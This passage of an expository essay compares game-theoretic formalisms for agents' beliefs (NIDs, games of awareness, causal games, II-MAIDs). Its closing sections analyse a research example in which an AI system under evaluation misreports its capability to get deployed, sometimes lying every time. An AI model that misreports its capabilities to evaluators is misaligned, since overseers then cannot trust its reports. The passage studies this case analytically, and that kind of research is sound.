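Games of awareness came closest to NIDs in spirit. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) study players who don't know that some moves exist. In their opening example, A can end the game and receive 1, or pass the move to B. B has one reply that leaves A with 0 and another that makes passing worthwhile. If A doesn't know about the second reply, A ends the game, even though passing is part of a Nash equilibrium.

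Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a set of games. One game is the modeller's view, and the others are games that players may believe they are playing. A rule specifies which game each player has in mind at each point. Their equilibrium assigns each player a strategy for every game that the player may believe in, much as a NID assigns strategies to blocks. They note that the idea "has much in common with the intuition behind" NIDs. They also extend it to players who disagree about payoffs or probabilities and have no common prior.

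Gal and Pfeffer list several advantages of NIDs over games of awareness. The strongest is again that a NID agent may depart from its best response. They also argue that games of awareness need a modeller who knows the real game and that NIDs don't. Their example, the baseball game with expert advice, is a poor illustration because they elsewhere identify its Top-level block with reality. The runner's-speed example, where Top-level is only Bob's opinion, would have illustrated the point better. Halpern and Rêgo's games of awareness have the advantage of allowing a player to be wrong about who moves next, whereas converting a NID to a MAID can fail when blocks disagree about the order of moves.

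An earlier framework, published by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee in 2001, represents each agent's models of the others as a tree of payoff matrices. As Gal and Pfeffer describe it, all agents in the tree are rational, and the payoffs incorporate uncertainty about the world, so the tree is hard to read, as a list of types is.

Interactive dynamic influence diagrams represent decisions from the viewpoint of one agent that acts repeatedly and revises its models of the others. Doshi and colleagues based them partly on NIDs. They took the Mod node and its switch from Gal and Pfeffer, and they call the single-step version "a type of NID" in which each block contains only one decision. Nesting has to stop at a lowest level, where the other agent has no model of anyone, so loops are impossible. The solution is the one agent's best policy given its beliefs, whereas NIDs compute equilibrium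 solutions for a set of agents, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017).

Doshi and colleagues objected that NIDs apply only to "static single play games". This is a little harsh, given the two-pitch and toothpaste examples, but in rock-paper-scissors a separate learning algorithm carried information from one round to the next. Building such updates into the diagram takes much more computation, because each possible action and observation of the other agent can turn one model of it into a new one. If an agent starts with two models of another that has three actions and six possible observations, it may have 2 × 18² = 648 models by the third step. In *Exploiting Model Equivalences*, Zeng and Doshi reduce the number by merging models that predict the same behaviour, since only the predicted behaviour affects what the first agent should do.

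Pfeffer returned to Bayesian games in 2010, in work with Dimitrios Antos on games without a common prior. They still used blocks, but each block now combined a view of the game with beliefs about the other players. They connected the blocks in a belief graph.

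## What did research on causal games and agent incentives take from NIDs?

Research on causal games and agent incentives took very little from NIDs, at least directly. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows stand for causes, so that a modeller can ask what would happen if someone changed part of the game. Hammond, Fox and colleagues introduced causal games in *Reasoning about causality in games* (2023), and named Koller and Milch's MAIDs and Judea Pearl's theory of causation as their starting points. They mention NIDs only in their survey of related work, in a list of other graphical models of games. They write that most of these models were developed for computational reasons and that none includes rigorous causal reasoning.

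They are right about causation. An arrow between two chance nodes in a NID means only that one affects the probabilities of the other, and Gal and Pfeffer define no operation for intervening on a node. The remark about motives fits NIDs less well, since Gal and Pfeffer valued compactness but mainly wanted to describe what players believe. In an earlier paper by much of the same team, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) give a better description, saying that NIDs represent agents' mental models as nodes in a graph. But they too set NIDs aside, because they wanted to deepen the theory of MAIDs rather than propose another representation. They left open whether their results also apply to NIDs.

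### What causal games add to MAIDs

Hammond and colleagues illustrate causal games with a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree and decides whether to make an offer. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

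If half of all workers are hard-working, one equilibrium is for nobody to go to university and the firm to hire everyone. Suppose the share of hard workers then falls to a quarter. If the firm has already fixed its rule, it keeps hiring everyone and loses an average of 0.75 per applicant. If it learns of the change before choosing a rule, it can reject everyone and lose only 0.25.

Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. To distinguish them, they add a second layer of nodes to the MAID and call the result a mechanised game. Each decision gets a new parent, the decision-rule variable, whose value is the whole rule the agent follows, such as "hire everyone". Each chance or utility node gets a new parent that holds its probability table. Arrows also run into the decision-rule variables from other new nodes, because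 the firm's best rule depends on the share of hard workers and on the worker's own rule. These arrows can form loops, as when each player's best rule depends on the other's.

### A likeness to the Mod node

A decision-rule variable looks a little like a Mod node. Each is a parent of a decision and affects what the agent does, and the agent observes neither when choosing an action. They differ in that a Mod node selects a mental model, while a decision-rule variable holds the strategy itself.

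NIDs and mechanised games also differ in whose view they represent. A NID has a separate Mod node for each agent's opinion of how a decision will come about, so Alice and Bob can disagree about how Alice decides. A mechanised game cannot represent this disagreement because it has only one decision-rule variable per decision. A modeller can still describe an agent who reasons imperfectly, such as one who settles for a payoff close to the best available, but that description is the modeller's assumption and does not represent what the other players think.

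The similarity is weak evidence that one idea came from the other, because both could plausibly have come from Koller and Milch's earlier test for whether one decision matters to another. That test adds an extra parent to a decision and checks which payoffs the parent can reach. Hammond and colleagues use the test and extend it to other kinds of node. They trace the word "mechanism" partly to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing the rules of games.

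### The closer link is a different paper

Gal and Pfeffer influenced this research through their work on MAIDs rather than NIDs. In a 2007 paper, they asked when an agent has any reason to care which action it takes. As Hammond and colleagues recount, Gal and Pfeffer found four patterns of reasoning that can give an agent such a reason, and a test on the graph for each. One pattern is signalling, which occurs in the job market example. The firm's payoff doesn't depend on whether the worker has a degree, so a degree can help the worker get the job only through what the firm infers from it. Another pattern is manipulation, in which an agent acts to change what another agent will want to do.

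The 2021 paper implements these patterns in an open-source program for working with MAIDs, and suggests studying which of them arise under stricter versions of Nash equilibrium. The 2023 paper counts manipulation and signalling among the concepts that causal games can express. Gal also examined James Fox's doctoral thesis on causal games, so Gal knew the later work, but this doesn't show that the work drew on NIDs.

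NIDs were even less useful for research on agent incentives. Tom Everitt of DeepMind and his colleagues developed much of this research with causal influence diagrams, which have a single agent. They wanted to tell from the graph alone what an agent would have reason to do. An agent has a response incentive towards a variable if its decision depends on that variable under every optimal policy. It has an instrumental control incentive if it can gain by influencing the variable. An instrumental control incentive is possible only if the graph has a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to one of the agent's payoffs.

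Hammond and colleagues apply both tests to a robot that helps a human whose preferences it can't observe. They treat both agents' earlier actions as fixed, which leaves the robot a single decision. The robot has an incentive to respond to the human's preferences, which it can infer from the human's last action, and an incentive to influence what happens next. The calculation doesn't use either agent's beliefs about how the other decides. Papers on incentives have rarely studied problems that needed a NID, whether or not they mention NIDs.

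That changes with several agents, a case Hammond and colleagues call their priority for future work. For example, extra information can hurt a player whose opponents know about it, though it can never hurt a lone decision-maker. Yet they assume that the agents in their causal games share a common prior and all know the structure of the game. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for judging intent, which arguably makes sense only relative to what the agent believed, and they leave a detailed treatment of subjective beliefs to later research.

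### The problem returns in 2025

Foxabbott and colleagues took up that problem two years later with a formalism they call an incomplete information MAID, or II-MAID. They thank Everitt and Fox for comments and describe NIDs as similar to their own work, but they start formally from a model of beliefs in a game theory textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir.

An II-MAID consists of a set of agents, a set of subjective MAIDs and a mark on the one subjective MAID that is true. Each subjective MAID S combines an ordinary MAID with one belief per agent:

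S = (Mˢ, Pᵢˢ for every agent i)

Mˢ is the game, and Pᵢˢ is a probability distribution over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. Like a list of types in a Bayesian game, a finite set can encode beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Foxabbott and colleagues add one requirement, called coherence:

Pᵢˢ(all S′ in which Pᵢˢ′ = Pᵢˢ) = 1

In words, agents know their own beliefs, and rule out any subjective MAID in which they would believe something else.

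They prove that II-MAIDs can represent the same situations as a set of game trees over which the players have beliefs but no common prior. The translation preserves each agent's expected payoff, so equilibria carry over. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and its agents remember what they have seen and done.

An II-MAID and a NID both let a player be wrong about the game and about the other players' beliefs. The II-MAID has a clear advantage in that its diagrams never have to merge, so unlike a NID's blocks they can safely disagree about who moves first. But it has no counterpart to self-modelling, in which an agent works out the best action and then may do something else. Foxabbott and colleagues let a modeller fix an agent's policy in advance, much as a NID uses an automaton, but an agent with a fixed policy has no beliefs from which to derive a best response. An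 II-MAID as a whole is also not a graph, so it can't be drawn like a NID's network of blocks.

### Do NIDs assume a common prior?

Foxabbott and colleagues identify a different advantage. They write that NIDs build hierarchies of belief "under the assumption of a common prior over types, which we drop".

The 2008 article contradicts this. Gal and Pfeffer call it "natural to relax the common prior assumption within NIDs", and in their conclusion they list the lack of a common prior among the situations NIDs can express. The runner's-speed example has no common prior. Their method for turning a Bayesian game into a NID doesn't need one either, since each type keeps its own beliefs.

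This is a guess, but the misreading may come from the conversion to a single MAID, whose one joint probability distribution can look like a shared prior. But that distribution includes every agent's Mod nodes, which record separate opinions. Foxabbott and colleagues also list Antos and Pfeffer's 2010 paper among the works that relax the assumption, so they knew that one of the inventors of NIDs had worked without it.

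### An AI system that mistakes the test

Their running example is a good test because it has no common prior and fits into a NID with two blocks. A human is evaluating an AI system, which has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. The AI knows its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI's payoff is 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not.

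In reality, the human is testing for honesty and can see the AI's true capability. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The AI wrongly believes the test is for dangerous capability and that the human sees only the report. In that imagined test, the human gets 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one. The AI also thinks that both sides know all this. The human understands the AI's mistake.

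As in the runner's-speed example, no common prior fits these beliefs, because the AI rules out the situation the human is certain of.

The NID's Top-level block contains the honesty test, and its second block, Imagined, contains the capability test. Two Mod nodes in Top-level select Imagined with probability 1. One holds the human's belief about how the AI chooses its report. The other holds the AI's own belief about this, and it selects Imagined because the AI actually decides by its mistaken picture. Every Mod node in Imagined selects Imagined, since the AI sees no disagreement there.

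Foxabbott and colleagues pick an equilibrium of the imagined test in which the AI always reports low and the human deploys only systems that report low. The AI therefore expects to be deployed every time and to get a payoff of 1. The real human deploys it only when its capability is low, so the AI gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It would have got 1 by reporting honestly, but it expected only 0.8 from honesty because it believed the human would reject any system that reported high. The NID can reproduce this outcome but, as in the toothpaste example, does not settle which response is best in Top-level.

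The imagined test has other equilibria. In one, the AI always reports high because it expects the human to deploy systems that report high and reject those that report low. It would again expect a utility of 1, but the real human would catch it lying nine times in ten, and it would get −0.8. In both formalisms, Nash equilibrium leaves open which of these outcomes occurs.

### Can an agent expect irrational play from others?

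Foxabbott and colleagues have another objection to Nash equilibrium when beliefs conflict. Nash equilibrium only requires each agent to respond well according to the beliefs it really holds. The real human is certain of the honesty test, so what they would do in the imagined test doesn't affect their expected payoff. Any behaviour there, even deploying at random, therefore counts as a best response. As a result, the AI may expect random behaviour from a human it has every reason to think is rational.

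This is a fair objection to Nash equilibrium as they define it for II-MAIDs, but it doesn't apply to the NID equilibrium in this example. In the Imagined block, the human has a separate decision node and a payoff that depends on that decision. If the AI always reports low, deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the imagined human, while tossing a coin is worth only 0.2. The coin toss is therefore not an equilibrium choice, even though the human in that block exists only in the AI's beliefs.

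The same is true of the NID that Gal and Pfeffer build from a Bayesian game, where even types that nobody actually has play a best response to their own beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues define such a condition for game trees, called Bayesian equilibrium, which requires a best response in every possible state of the world. They say II-MAIDs don't inherit it because it applies at a stage before the players learn their types, and II-MAIDs leave that stage out. But the condition as they write it uses only what each agent expects in each state, given its beliefs there. A modeller could apply the same requirement to every subjective MAID and rule out the coin toss without a new solution concept.

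Their own remedy is recursive best response, which applies when the chain of beliefs has a definite end. At the bottom, the modeller fixes everyone's behaviour except one agent's, and that agent picks the best reply. The reply then becomes a fixed policy one level up, and the process repeats until it reaches the real game. In the evaluation game it runs as follows:

1. The AI supposes that the human expects honest reports.
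2. A human with that expectation, in the imagined test, would deploy only systems that report low.
3. The AI therefore always reports low.
4. The real human foresees this, sees the true capability and deploys the AI only when the report is true.

This gives a single answer, which the equilibrium approach does not, but the answer depends on the assumption the reasoning starts from. If the AI instead assumed that the human expected every report to be the reverse of the truth, the same steps would lead it to report high every time, and it would get −0.8.

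Foxabbott and colleagues say that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This claim seems too strong for a chain of beliefs that stops. In their example, they suggest the AI may believe that the human isn't treating it as an agent that maximises its payoff. The procedure guarantees rational choices only at the levels above the fixed policies.

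The steps closely resemble the levels of second-guessing in Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors player, which also start from an automaton. A NID could represent them with a third block in which the AI always reports honestly. The modeller would have to link the AI's capability in that block to its capability in Imagined, because the standard conversion draws the two separately. Without the link, the imagined human would learn nothing about the system under test from a report, and would deploy the system whatever it reported.
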